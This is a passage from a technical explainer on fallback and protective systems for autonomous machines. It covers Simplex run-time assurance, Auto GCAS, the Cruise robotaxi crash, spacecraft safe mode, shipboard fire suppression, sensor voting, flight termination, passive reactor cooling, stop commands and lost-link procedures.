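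1. The complex main controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates the state that the machine would reach by carrying it out.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command passes unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over. It is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, and may do nothing more than brake in the lane.

The switching rule needs a precise definition of the states from which the backup can succeed. Let *x* be the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and write each safety requirement as a function φᵢ(*x*) that must not be negative. The states that satisfy all the requirements at a given moment form the constraint set

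*A* = {*x* : φᵢ(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *i*}.

Belonging to *A* is not enough. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour still satisfies the requirement not to touch the wall. They therefore define a safe set *S* as a subset of *A* that the machine never leaves under its controller:

if *x*(*t*₀) is in *S*, then *x*(*t*) is in *S* for all *t* ≥ *t*₀.

For a given backup controller, the largest such set is the recoverable set

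*R* = {*x* : starting from *x*, the backup keeps the machine in *A* for all later times}.

A better backup might succeed from more states. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve with the same brakes, engine and steering, and it always contains *R*.

For the vehicle at 30 m/s, suppose the only danger is a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, and the backup brakes at 3 m/s² after a delay of half a second. At speed *v*, the recoverable set contains all states with

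*d* ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*²/6,

which again gives 165 metres. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s², a harder-braking backup could stop the vehicle in about 71 metres. A vehicle 100 metres from the obstacle is therefore in the viability kernel but outside *R*, and the gentle backup can no longer save it. The monitor also has to look one cycle ahead. If the main controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second before the next check, the switch has to come at about 170 metres.

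A gentle backup therefore leaves the main controller less room and takes over more often. How the monitor determines *R* involves a similar trade-off. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that calculating reachable states at run time permits more ambitious driving but needs computing power that small onboard computers may lack. Checking against a set calculated beforehand takes less computing power, but the set has to be conservative. The paper identifies regions at design time and constructs the safe region from them at run time, according to the context.

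The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², the same braking takes 450 metres, and a monitor set for 3 m/s² would switch far too late. The designers have to include ice in the calculation or keep the vehicle off icy roads. They also need a separate rule for returning control to the main controller, because the two controllers could keep alternating if control returned as soon as the machine re-entered *R*.

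### When the main controller is learned

Run-time assurance suits controllers based on machine learning because the monitor does not depend on how the main controller works. Engineers can retrain a neural network without verifying the monitor and backup again. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex architecture as a complement to design-time testing and verification. A learned system will meet conditions in operation that differ from its training data, however thorough the testing and verification are.

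Learned components also fail in ways that ordinary fault detection misses. A neural network that fails to detect a pedestrian can still pass every self-test and reset its watchdog timer on time. A second copy of the network would probably miss the same pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore argues for functional redundancy, which uses different algorithms or kinds of sensor so that the redundant channels share fewer weaknesses.

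A more serious difficulty is that the monitor needs an accurate value of *x*. If the distance to the nearest obstacle comes from a learned perception system that has missed the obstacle, the monitor will calculate that the car is well inside *R* and will not trigger the fallback. The car then crashes because the input was wrong, even though every step of the proof is correct. An earlier variant, Neural Simplex, passes some information from the safe controller to the complex one to avoid unnecessary fallbacks, but only at the level of control commands. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to perception, where the learned and safety components can exchange more information. Even so, the system still has to place some trust in the learned part. Hobbs and colleagues, who are generally enthusiastic about run-time assurance, say that it does not replace some confidence in the main controller.

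### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Run-time assurance has been used in service on the F-16 fighter, with the human pilot as the unverified main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

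The system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether it is about to hit the ground. If so, it commands a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull at the last moment. As a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s loses about 140 metres for every second it spends rolling. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend its path upwards, which gives a curve with a radius of about a kilometre and loses another 300 metres. With a roll of one to two seconds, the lowest height from which the aircraft can recover is therefore about 450 to 600 metres above the ground. Acting much earlier would interfere with ordinary low flying.

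Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that flight testers completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours before the system entered service. According to *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from its maker, Lockheed Martin, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014, and more than 600 F-16s now carry it. The individual saves are persuasive, because an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. But a count of saves does not show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in such crashes, but the laboratory helped to develop the system, and the list of saves cannot confirm this figure.

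The record also has limited relevance to crewless machines, because the backup had to work for only a few seconds before the student regained consciousness and took over the recovery. An aircraft with nobody aboard needs another controller that can keep flying it and then land it.

### Degraded modes

Many faults do not require an immediate stop. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, filed an engineering analysis with its California regulator that includes the company's five degraded states:

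| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Continues until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to base |
| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually under the secondary system and steers clear of high-risk places such as junctions |
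| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

As the fault gets worse, the car has a poorer choice of stopping places, so it may be safer for it to pull over for a moderate fault than to carry on until it can only stop in its lane.

In state 2, the car keeps driving within a restricted operating domain. Designers might use the braking formula to set the new limits. Suppose a car loses its long-range sensor and can detect obstacles only up to 80 metres away. With the same half-second delay and braking at 3 m/s², it can stop within that distance from about 20 m/s, or 74 km/h. It could safely continue on a road where that is a normal speed, but on a motorway that speed might be slow enough to create a new hazard. Kröger and Brettin cite proposals for such restricted domains, including one that would let a vehicle drive more slowly in freezing weather.

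Autoware's *Fail-safe*, the documentation of an open-source driving system, describes how software can manage a minimal risk manoeuvre. When the system detects an abnormality, it leaves its normal state and starts the manoeuvre, which ends in either success or failure. It can escalate from a comfortable stop to an emergency stop but cannot switch back, which prevents it from alternating between the two while the car is still moving. The system can also pull over, but the standard launch configuration disables this option.

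The fallback also has an operating domain, which designers can easily overlook. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection degrades halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system may be unable to perform a proper fallback because it is outside the conditions it was designed for. They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated onboard system could still complete a minimal risk manoeuvre. This applies the Simplex rule to the choice of route, since the car should go only where its backup can handle the conditions.

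### Spacecraft safe mode

Most modern uncrewed spacecraft have a fallback control mode called safe mode. Onboard software switches the spacecraft into it when a measurement goes far outside its normal range or a computer resets unexpectedly. A command-loss timer can also trigger it when the spacecraft has received no commands from Earth for a long time. The software does not need to diagnose the fault first, because the same simple mode suits many faults.

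The spacecraft first switches off the science instruments and everything else that is not essential. If it is tumbling, the most urgent task is to stop the rotation and point the solar panels at the Sun, because otherwise parts of it may overheat or freeze, or the battery may run out. It then keeps itself warm and listens for commands on an antenna that receives from almost every direction. Engineers on Earth download the diagnostic data, look for the cause and switch the equipment back on step by step, which can take hours to weeks.

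This works well because a spacecraft far from any planet has little to collide with and can run on solar power for a long time. Its battery limits how long it can take to turn towards the Sun, but this is usually much longer than a car has to respond to a fault. In August 2009, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter went into safe mode for the eighth time since its launch four years earlier. Engineers kept it in safe mode for more than three months and then returned it to service. New Horizons entered safe mode ten days before its closest approach to Pluto in 2015 because of a timing conflict in its commands, and lost only a little science data.

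Safe mode still depends on the spacecraft pointing the right way. In November 2006, Mars Global Surveyor was in safe mode but wrongly oriented, and the Sun overheated and destroyed its batteries. Safe mode can also interrupt an operation that must continue. When Cassini fired its engine to enter orbit around Saturn, the mission team suppressed safe mode because an interrupted burn would have meant losing most of the mission anyway. A switching rule may therefore have to change with the phase of the mission, and someone has to remember to restore it afterwards.

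### The Cruise robotaxi

A spacecraft in safe mode needs very little information about its surroundings, whereas a car pulling over needs a great deal. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. This is probably the accident that Tandon and colleagues described in two conflicting ways.

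The engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis is part of Cruise's filing, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the manoeuvre. The manoeuvre resulted from two pieces of wrong information. Just before the impact, the lidar (laser scanning) sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The collision software used this tracking data to locate the impact and classified it as a side collision. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side collision it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled in its map, so the software rejected the car's position and searched for another.

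The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian and started moving again at 1.83 seconds. At 3.8 seconds, a wheel began to spin because her body resisted the car's motion. Two seconds later, the accumulated difference between the wheels' rotations put the car into a degraded state, which made it stop. It was stationary 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that it could otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (about 30 metres). Fault detection limited the harm only because a trapped person happened to produce the same symptom as a wheel problem.

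The software did not have the pedestrian's correct position. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Better recognition of pedestrians would not necessarily have prevented the dragging, because when choosing its response to a collision, the software already treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person, even if it could not identify the object. A Simplex monitor that relied on the same tracking data would also have approved the manoeuvre.

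Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving, because its recent data indicated that it had probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Staff in Arizona had a live connection within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

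The timing rule sets a deadline for stopping, but after this collision there was no similar urgency to move again. The earlier example of a car stopped in a motorway lane used an invented collision risk of 1 in 100,000 per minute. At that rate, waiting 30 seconds for a remote operator would have added a risk of 1 in 200,000. The wait could be longer if the connection failed, and a blocked lane can delay an ambulance. But a rule against moving after any collision until someone has checked around and under the car would have prevented the dragging, even with the wrong impact location and the faulty map.

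## Emergency procedures and protective equipment that start themselves

Protective equipment, such as fire-suppression systems and shutdown valves, is normally idle. It is needed because a fallback control mode can keep a damaged machine under control but cannot put out a fire. On an unattended machine, this equipment has to start without a person checking that the emergency is real, so designers must decide beforehand how much evidence should trigger it and what happens if one of its parts fails.

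### Sensor, logic and actuator

In a protective function, a sensor measures a quantity such as tank pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with a limit, and an actuator does the physical work, such as closing a valve. Designers often make a loss of power trigger the function too. For example, compressed air can hold the valve open against a spring, which closes it if the air or the control signal is lost.

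Every part of the chain has to work, so its chance of failure is roughly the sum of its parts' chances. Suppose that in an emergency the sensors fail three times in 10,000, the logic once in 10,000 and the valve once in 100. The chain then fails about 1 per cent of the time, almost always because of the valve. Better sensors would hardly help, but a second, independent valve on the same pipe would cut the chance of failure to about 0.05 per cent. A stuck valve also goes unnoticed until an emergency or a proof test.

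The protective function needs its own parts because the normal controller may have caused the emergency. If a tank overfills because the controller's level sensor has stuck, a shutdown function that reads the same sensor will not act. The reverse-running detector on the Yokohama train failed this way because it relied on the direction wire that had broken. DNV's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021), a report on assessing the risks of autonomous ships, counts a safeguard as independent only if it does not depend on whatever started the event. Putting the function in a separate box is not enough to meet this test, because two computers in separate housings can still share a power supply, a cable duct or a designer's wrong assumption.

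### From a written procedure to an executable one

A ship's written fire procedure lists the main steps, and the crew fill in the rest, such as what to do if a damper (the flap that closes a ventilation duct) jams. An executable version has to include these details. The table gives a simplified example for an engine room fire.

| Element | What the system does | How it confirms this | If that fails |
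|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compares smoke and heat detectors | Both give an alarm | If one has a known fault, relies on the other |
| Preconditions | Starts emergency power outside the engine room and checks for people | Stable voltage, no one logged as aboard | Starts a second supply; sounds a warning and waits for a set time |
| Action 1 | Stops the engine and fuel pumps and closes the fuel valves | Fuel pressure falls | Closes another valve at the tank |
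| Action 2 | Stops the fans and closes the dampers | Airflow stops | Tries once more, then continues |
| Action 3 | Releases the gas | Gas concentration reaches its target | Opens the reserve bottles |
| Action 4 | Keeps the room closed | Temperature falls, inside and next door | Cools the surrounding walls with water |

The order matters because running fans would blow the gas out of the room, and stopping the engine may cut the electricity that the later steps need. Each confirmation should measure the effect of the action, because a damper controller that reports "closed" may only be repeating the command it received.

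The last column is the hardest to write, because it requires decisions that an officer would normally make on the spot. Suppose a damper sticks open and air leaks through a 500-cubic-metre room at half a cubic metre per second. If the gas starts at a concentration *C*₀ and mixes evenly, then after *t* seconds it has fallen to

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ e^(−0.5*t*/500).

The gas concentration falls from 40 per cent to below 30 per cent in less than five minutes, while the engine may stay hot enough to reignite leaking fuel for much longer. Releasing all the gas at once could therefore waste it, but retrying the damper indefinitely would let the fire grow. The procedure in the table allows one retry and keeps some bottles in reserve. Other choices are defensible, but every branch needs a time limit so that the procedure cannot get stuck.

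### Voting between sensors

The sensor that triggers the equipment can fail by missing a real fire, with probability *p*, or by getting stuck in a false alarm at some point during a voyage, with probability *q*.

In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either of two sensors can trigger the system. It fails to act only if both miss the fire, which has the probability *p*², but it acts needlessly if either gets stuck. Requiring both to agree reverses the trade-off. A two-out-of-three arrangement acts when at least two of three sensors agree, so it fails to act if exactly two miss the fire or all three do:

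3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Replacing *p* with *q* in the same calculation gives the probability of needless action. The table uses *p* = 1 per cent and *q* = 5 per cent and assumes that the sensors fail independently.

| Arrangement | Fails to act | Result | Acts needlessly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | *p* | 1% | *q* | 5% |
| One out of two | *p*² | 0.01% | 2*q* − *q*² | 9.75% |
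| Two out of two | 2*p* − *p*² | 1.99% | *q*² | 0.25% |
| Two out of three | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 0.03% | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ | 0.73% |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it misses fewer fires than a single sensor and also triggers needlessly less often. Compared with one-out-of-two voting, it misses three times as many fires but triggers needlessly only about a thirteenth as often.

Common-cause failures remove much of this benefit. If one missed fire in ten has a cause that blinds all the sensors at once, such as a coat of oily dirt, these failures contribute 0.1 per cent to the miss rate. The total for two out of three rises from 0.03 to about 0.12 per cent, and one out of two is only slightly better, at about 0.11 per cent. A fourth sensor might help if it worked on a different physical principle, but another of the same kind would be nearly useless.

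The arrangement also changes when a sensor fails and nobody replaces it. The logic can treat the failed sensor as a vote for action, so that one vote from the remaining two is enough, or ignore it and require the remaining two to agree. This choice matters for the hour or so that a replacement takes on a crewed ship, but it may determine the protection for the rest of the voyage on a crewless one.

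These formulas need accurate values of *p* and *q*, which makers can estimate for a smoke detector but not easily for software. DNV expected many of the failures on autonomous ships to come from software and dropped probability from its method. It rates each event by the severity of the worst outcome and the effectiveness of the safeguards. This avoids invented probabilities, but makers can't use the ratings to determine whether a third sensor is worth buying.

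### What a needless trip costs

On a crewed ship, a needless trip (a shutdown or gas release with no real emergency) might delay the voyage by an hour while an engineer goes below, finds the faulty detector and restarts the engine. On an uncrewed ship, the engine stays off until a remote operator can rule out a fire or a tug arrives. If the system has already released its gas, nobody is aboard to refill the bottles, and the ship has no protection against a real fire later in the voyage.

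The cost of a trip can change which voting arrangement is best. The expected loss per voyage is

*f* × *P*(fails to act) × *L* + *P*(acts needlessly) × *N*,

where *f* is the chance of a fire, *L* the loss if the system misses it and *N* the cost of a needless trip. Take a chance of fire of 1 in 1,000 and a ship worth $100 million. If a needless trip costs $10,000, two out of three has an expected loss of about $100 per voyage and two out of two about $2,000. If it costs $1 million, because of a long tow and a missed delivery, the figures are about $7,300 and $4,500. The better choice switches at a cost of roughly $410,000. The dollar figures are invented and cover only property. Where a missed fire could kill people, *L* is far higher and the case for two out of three is correspondingly stronger.

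Recovery can be slow even with plenty of people available. Scientific American's *Unlucky number 13?* reported that automated safety features stopped the launch of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, in July 2026, just as its engines began to fire. The rocket remained standing and intact, so the abort may well have been justified. According to Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026), the booster returned to the launch pad only after a week of work.

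### Fire on a ship with nobody aboard

Carbon dioxide can smother an engine-room fire, but the concentration that does so also kills people. A crew therefore has to clear the room and account for everyone before releasing the gas, and the fire grows in the meantime. On a ship with no one aboard, the system can flood the room within seconds of confirming the fire. Designers could also keep a sealed compartment permanently low in oxygen, so most fires could not start.

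Crewless ships sometimes have people aboard, however. Technicians come aboard in port, and under IMO's MASS Code such ships should also be able to accommodate people they rescue at sea. Chapter 20, on fire, therefore calls for a warning on board before and during the release of an extinguishing system. It must also be possible to isolate the system safely and verify this before anyone enters the compartment.

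However, someone may leave the system disconnected after isolating it, and the ship would then sail without fire protection. Chapter 24 covers a similar problem with machinery, which should not start by itself or by remote command while someone is servicing it. There should also be measures for reactivating the machinery safely afterwards. Chapter 20 has no such provision on reactivation, but remote operators should be able to see the status of all active fire protection.

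With no one present, it is harder to tell a real fire from a faulty sensor. An engineer can open a door, see steam from a leaking pipe and cancel the alarm. The code instead requires separate means of detecting, confirming and locating a fire, and the first two should be independent of each other. If the gas is released only after both detection and confirmation, this is a two-out-of-two vote. It prevents most needless releases but, with the probabilities above, nearly doubles the chance of missing a fire compared with a single sensor. Using several detectors of different kinds for each task would reduce this problem, as would a rule that a known fault in the confirming camera does not block the release.

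The code also limits how far the effects of a fire may spread. If a fire breaks out in a compartment directly linked to controlling the ship, the ship should stay under control or enter a fallback state. A fire confined to any other compartment should cause neither a loss of control nor a fallback. Under this rule, putting two control computers in the same room would be a poor design, however reliable each one is, because a single fire could destroy both.

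After releasing the gas, the system has to check whether the gas worked. The code calls for means of tracking smoke and the temperature in neighbouring spaces, and for monitoring the ship's stability throughout the firefighting. Water pumped in to fight a fire can capsize a ship, as happened to the liner *Normandie* in New York in 1942.

Chapter 20 does not itself require extinguishing equipment to start automatically. It requires remote and onboard control of all active fire protection, and a secondary alarm if nobody acknowledges the first, which helps little if the link is down. The code supplements the fire rules of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, so some automatic equipment may be compulsory anyway. But a designer who followed only the new chapter could leave the decision to release extinguishing gas to an operator who cannot be reached.

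Chapter 24 calls for enough electrical power to sustain fallback states and to run essential systems in an emergency for the periods set by SOLAS. For most emergency services on a cargo ship, that period is 18 hours. That gives a crew time to fight a fire or abandon ship, but a crewless ship in mid-ocean may wait days for a tug. Its pumps, sensors and radio would need a larger supply than the emergency minimum.

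### Rockets and drones that end their own flight

A rocket that has veered off course cannot stop and is dangerous wherever it comes down, so its last protective function is to break itself up while still over an empty area. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground sends the command by radio. An autonomous flight termination system instead carries its own navigation equipment and compares the rocket's path with limits loaded before launch. If the rocket crosses those limits, the system fires explosives to rupture the tanks.

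The first flight of the complete Starship, on 20 April 2023, tested such a system. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the rocket lost steering 85 seconds after lift-off (Foust, *Starship after the dust settles*). The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), wrote to SpaceX that the autonomous system issued a destruct command after the rocket deviated from its expected trajectory, and that Starship then broke up after "an unexpected delay".

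The letter does not give the length of the delay, but Musk put it at roughly 40 seconds and called it "way too long" in an online conversation reported by MyRGV (2023). The flight lasted 3 minutes 59 seconds, so the command must have come at about 3 minutes 20 seconds. A vehicle moving at 500 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 40 seconds, far enough to take it well past a boundary drawn on the assumption that it would break up at once.

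The sensors and logic worked, and the failure was at the actuator. According to Aerospace America, SpaceX said that all the detonators fired as expected. Musk said that the rocket needed a much longer detonation cord, and that falling into denser air had probably helped to destroy it. SpacePolicyOnline's *Starship Lifts Off, But Ends in a RUD* (2023) reported that SpaceX told the FAA on launch day that the system "activated as intended". That can be true of the command and the detonators even though the rocket kept flying, so a procedure should confirm the physical result.

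Fortune (2023) reported that leaking propellant on this flight caused fires that eventually cut the connection to the main flight computer. Because the termination system was independent of that computer, it still gave its command. The investigation led to 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. The system issued another destruct command on the second flight, in November 2023. The reasons were still unclear when AmericaSpace's *SpaceX Achieves Successful First Stage Burn, Starship Separation in IFT-2 Test Flight* (2023) was published.

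Breaking up a rocket also scatters debris, which is acceptable only if the area below is clear. ProPublica reported that Starship exploded at unexpected points in three of its five launches in one year, on a route that crosses busy Caribbean airspace. Whatever caused the explosions, the choice of safe state has to take the airspace into account.

A small drone can end its flight much less violently by cutting power to its motors. A drone company gives an example in EASA's *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document*, in which the European aviation regulator answers comments on its draft guidance. When a sensor detects that the drone has been tilted too far for a set number of seconds, it cuts the motor power and may also release a parachute.

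EASA's guidance assumes a termination system with a failure probability of 1 in 100 per flight hour. For one category of operation, the drone should leave the safety margin around its flight area less than once in 100,000 flight hours. By a rough calculation for one-hour flights, the drone meets this target if it needs the system no more than once in 1,000 hours. A fairly unreliable system is therefore good enough, but only if the fault that makes the drone fly away does not also disable the system, so the guidance requires it to be segregated from the flight controls.

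EASA's proposed *SAIL III Means of Compliance with OSO#18 “Envelope Protection”* (2023) classes the erroneous release of a parachute or termination system as a loss of control, in the same list as a crash. To prevent accidental activation by a pilot, it suggests measures such as requiring two separate actions and having the software check the input.

### Reactors that shut down and cool without power

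Cutting the power to a drone's motors ends the danger within seconds, but a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after shutdown because it keeps producing decay heat. Passive safety means using physical effects such as gravity for both shutdown and cooling, so that neither needs electricity, pumps or a person.

Shutting down the reactor is the simpler part. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails or the protective logic cuts the current, the rods fall in under their own weight and stop the chain reaction. Many reactors also have a physical feedback, with no moving parts, that slows the reaction as the fuel heats up.

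Cooling can work by natural circulation. Water heated in the core expands and becomes lighter, so it rises to a heat exchanger mounted above. There it gives up its heat, becomes denser and sinks back to the core. The pressure driving the flow is

Δ*P* = (ρ_cold − ρ_hot) × *g* × *h*,

where ρ is the density of the water, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *h* the height of the heat exchanger above the core. With densities of 800 and 750 kilograms per cubic metre and a height of 5 metres, this gives about 2.5 kilopascals, the pressure under 25 centimetres of water. The main pumps of a large reactor produce hundreds of kilopascals. Natural circulation therefore needs wide, clear pipes, and a pocket of gas at the top of the loop can stop it.

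Small reactors need far less cooling. A day after shutdown, a reactor that produces 10 megawatts of heat at full power still gives off about 50 kilowatts, which would boil away about 80 kilograms of water an hour. A suitable design can lose that much heat through its walls to the surrounding air, which does not run out.

Passive equipment can still fail. Control rods can jam, and gravity is less dependable on a ship that may heel over. A passive cooling system may also depend on valves that are not passive. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had a condenser that worked by natural circulation. Before the tsunami, the operators were opening and closing a valve to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and the valve was closed when the power failed. The control logic also treated the loss of battery power as a possible broken pipe and signalled the system's valves to close, which is safe if there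 is a leak but dangerous when the reactor needs cooling.

US rules for existing large reactors require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has started to relax this requirement for new designs. The Part 53 framework, which took effect on 29 April 2026, allows reduced staffing, according to the American Nuclear Society (ANS). Two days later, the NRC published its Part 57 proposal for very small reactors, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026).

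NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a summary on the regulator's website, states that applicants could include features for remote monitoring, remote operation and autonomous operation. The proposal also extends fitness-for-duty rules, on matters such as drug testing and fatigue, to people who run a reactor from a remote control station. A company could write its own version of these rules if the reactor needs no operator action to meet a set safety criterion, or if no credible operator or maintenance error could breach that criterion. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era* gives the limit on radiation from an accident as 1 rem, about the dose from a CT scan.

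Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might still oversee a whole fleet of autonomous reactors under Part 57. That could work well for isolated faults, but a storm or a software error might affect many reactors at once, and each would then have to rely on its passive systems. The magazine also explains that the NRC could analyze mainly the worst conceivable accident instead of many possible events. This would simplify licensing, but safety would then depend on having identified the worst case correctly.

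The presidential order behind the proposal set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for a final rule. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that on 22 October the NRC finalized a separate rule on data from government demonstration reactors, which the agency called the first major change to reactor regulations since the order. Part 57 was therefore still a proposal a month before its deadline. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the commission had asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, among other subjects.

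## Kill switches, stop commands and lost communication

Self-starting protective equipment acts only when its sensors detect an emergency. A person watching from a distance may notice a danger the sensors have missed and need to stop the machine. A kill switch does this by cutting the power. A stop command signals the control system to stop the machine, which allows more control over how and where it stops. An operator may need either one just when the communication link or the machine's software is failing.

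### What a stop does to the machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop in which the actuators lose power immediately. In category 1, the actuators keep power while they slow the machine and lose it only at standstill. In category 2, they keep power even after the machine has stopped. The US workplace safety agency OSHA notes that a category 2 stop lets a robot resume quickly and causes less wear on its electrical contacts, but the control system has to monitor the standstill, and any movement in the protected area triggers an immediate stop.

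According to a manual on ManualsLib, each joint of a robot arm may brake as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path and could hit something beside it. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path.

Cutting the power can also make a machine take longer to stop. A spinning disc of mass *m* and radius *r*, turning at ω radians per second against a braking torque τ, comes to rest after

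*t* = ½*mr*²ω / τ.

A 100-kilogram disc with a radius of half a metre, spinning at 3,000 revolutions per minute, coasts for about 13 minutes if only 5 newton-metres of bearing friction slow it. If the motor brakes it with 200 newton-metres, it stops in about 20 seconds.

However, a category 1 stop depends on a working motor and controller, and the fault may lie there. Designers can add a time limit after which the power goes off anyway. ManualsLib's *Safety manual for robot*, which covers ABB robots, describes an emergency stop that can be set to category 0 or category 1. In a category 1 stop, the robot loses power after one second or as soon as it stands still. The installer therefore has to judge whether an arm that leaves its path in a category 0 stop is worse than one that depends on its controller for another second.

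For some machines, cutting the power is the wrong action. A crane that holds scrap metal with an electromagnet drops its load. Ignoring air resistance, a drone hovering at 100 metres falls for about 4.5 seconds and hits the ground at roughly 160 km/h. A drone flying forward at 15 metres per second from the same height lands nearly 70 metres further on. Cutting a drone's motors makes sense only as flight termination, over ground that is clear of people. A driverless car needs power to steer, so a stop command should start a minimal risk manoeuvre instead of cutting the power.

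### A remote stop, step by step

Suppose a driverless quarry truck is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when an operator in an office sees someone walk onto the road. A remote stop could then work like this:

1. The operator presses the button. The control station sends a message containing the truck's identity, a running number and a cryptographic code that only an authorised station can produce.
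2. The truck checks all three. The code keeps strangers from stopping it, and the running number prevents an old message from taking effect again.
3. A simple safety controller, separate from the driving software, applies the brakes.
4. The truck confirms that it has received the command. Once its wheel sensors show no movement, it also confirms that it has stopped.
5. If the first confirmation does not arrive within half a second, the station repeats the command and warns the operator.

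The command may have arrived even if the confirmation did not, so sending it twice must have the same effect as sending it once.

Delays in a remote stop lengthen the truck's stopping distance. If the video reaches the office 0.3 seconds late, the operator reacts in 2 seconds, the command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the brakes take another 0.3 to engage, a truck travelling at 10 m/s covers 28 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 2.5 m/s² adds 20 metres, for a total of 48. The remote stop cannot protect a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead, so the truck needs its own obstacle detector.

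Authentication could also make the truck reject a genuine stop command if a key has expired or a clock is wrong. Without authentication, however, anyone with a transmitter could halt every truck in the quarry. For ships, IMO's MASS Code requires data to come from authenticated sources. An intruder who has taken over the control centre could still send commands that pass every check, so under the Code a separate mechanism should then cut the ship off from that centre. The ship should enter a fallback state unless another secure location can take control, and should reconnect to the original centre only after someone has validated the centre's security.

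Rules also differ on how many places can send a stop. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, as published by EUR-Lex (2026), using one control position must block the others, except for their stop controls. Under IMO's code, nobody should be able to control a ship from several locations at once, and there is no exception for stop controls. The difference is reasonable because an extra stop button on a factory machine rarely does harm, while a second person stopping a ship in a busy channel could cause a collision.

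### When silence triggers the action

A stop command cannot reach a machine if the link is down. Designers can solve this by making the machine need a repeated signal to keep running, so that it starts its fallback when the signal is missing. People who program industrial robots from close by use a hand-held version. OSHA describes a three-position switch that permits movement only while the person holds it in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, which is useful because a frightened person may do either.

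The control station sends a short radio message several times a second, and each message restarts a countdown on the machine. If the countdown runs out, the machine carries out a preset action. The countdown is a watchdog timer that monitors the radio link instead of the software.

Spacecraft use the same principle over days. Every command from Earth restarts a command-loss timer. If the timer runs out, the software acts as though the spacecraft can no longer receive commands and tries remedies such as switching to a spare receiver or entering safe mode. Stopping alone would not help, because the spacecraft would still be unable to receive a command to resume. The timer must run longer than any planned gap between commands, and controllers can send a harmless command just to restart it.

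Voyager 2 shows both the danger and the value of such a timer. In April 1978, controllers busy with Voyager 1 sent it no commands for a week. The timer ran out, and the software needlessly switched from a healthy main receiver to the backup, which turned out to have a fault that kept it from following changes in radio frequency. The software later switched back, but the main receiver failed permanently within about half an hour. A week later the timer ran out again and the software selected the backup. Engineers learned to adjust their transmissions to suit it, but without this second switch they could not have regained control of the spacecraft.

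A drone that loses its link has less time and shares the sky with other aircraft. In a typical lost-link procedure, the drone first continues or hovers for a few seconds in case the signal returns. It then flies at a preset height to a point where reception should be better and circles there. If the link stays down, it returns to base or lands at a prepared alternative site. Larger drones in the United States also switch their transponder to code 7400, which tells air traffic controllers that the link is lost. Controllers can keep other aircraft clear only if they know the route in advance, so a predictable route may be safer than a cleverer one the drone works out on the spot.

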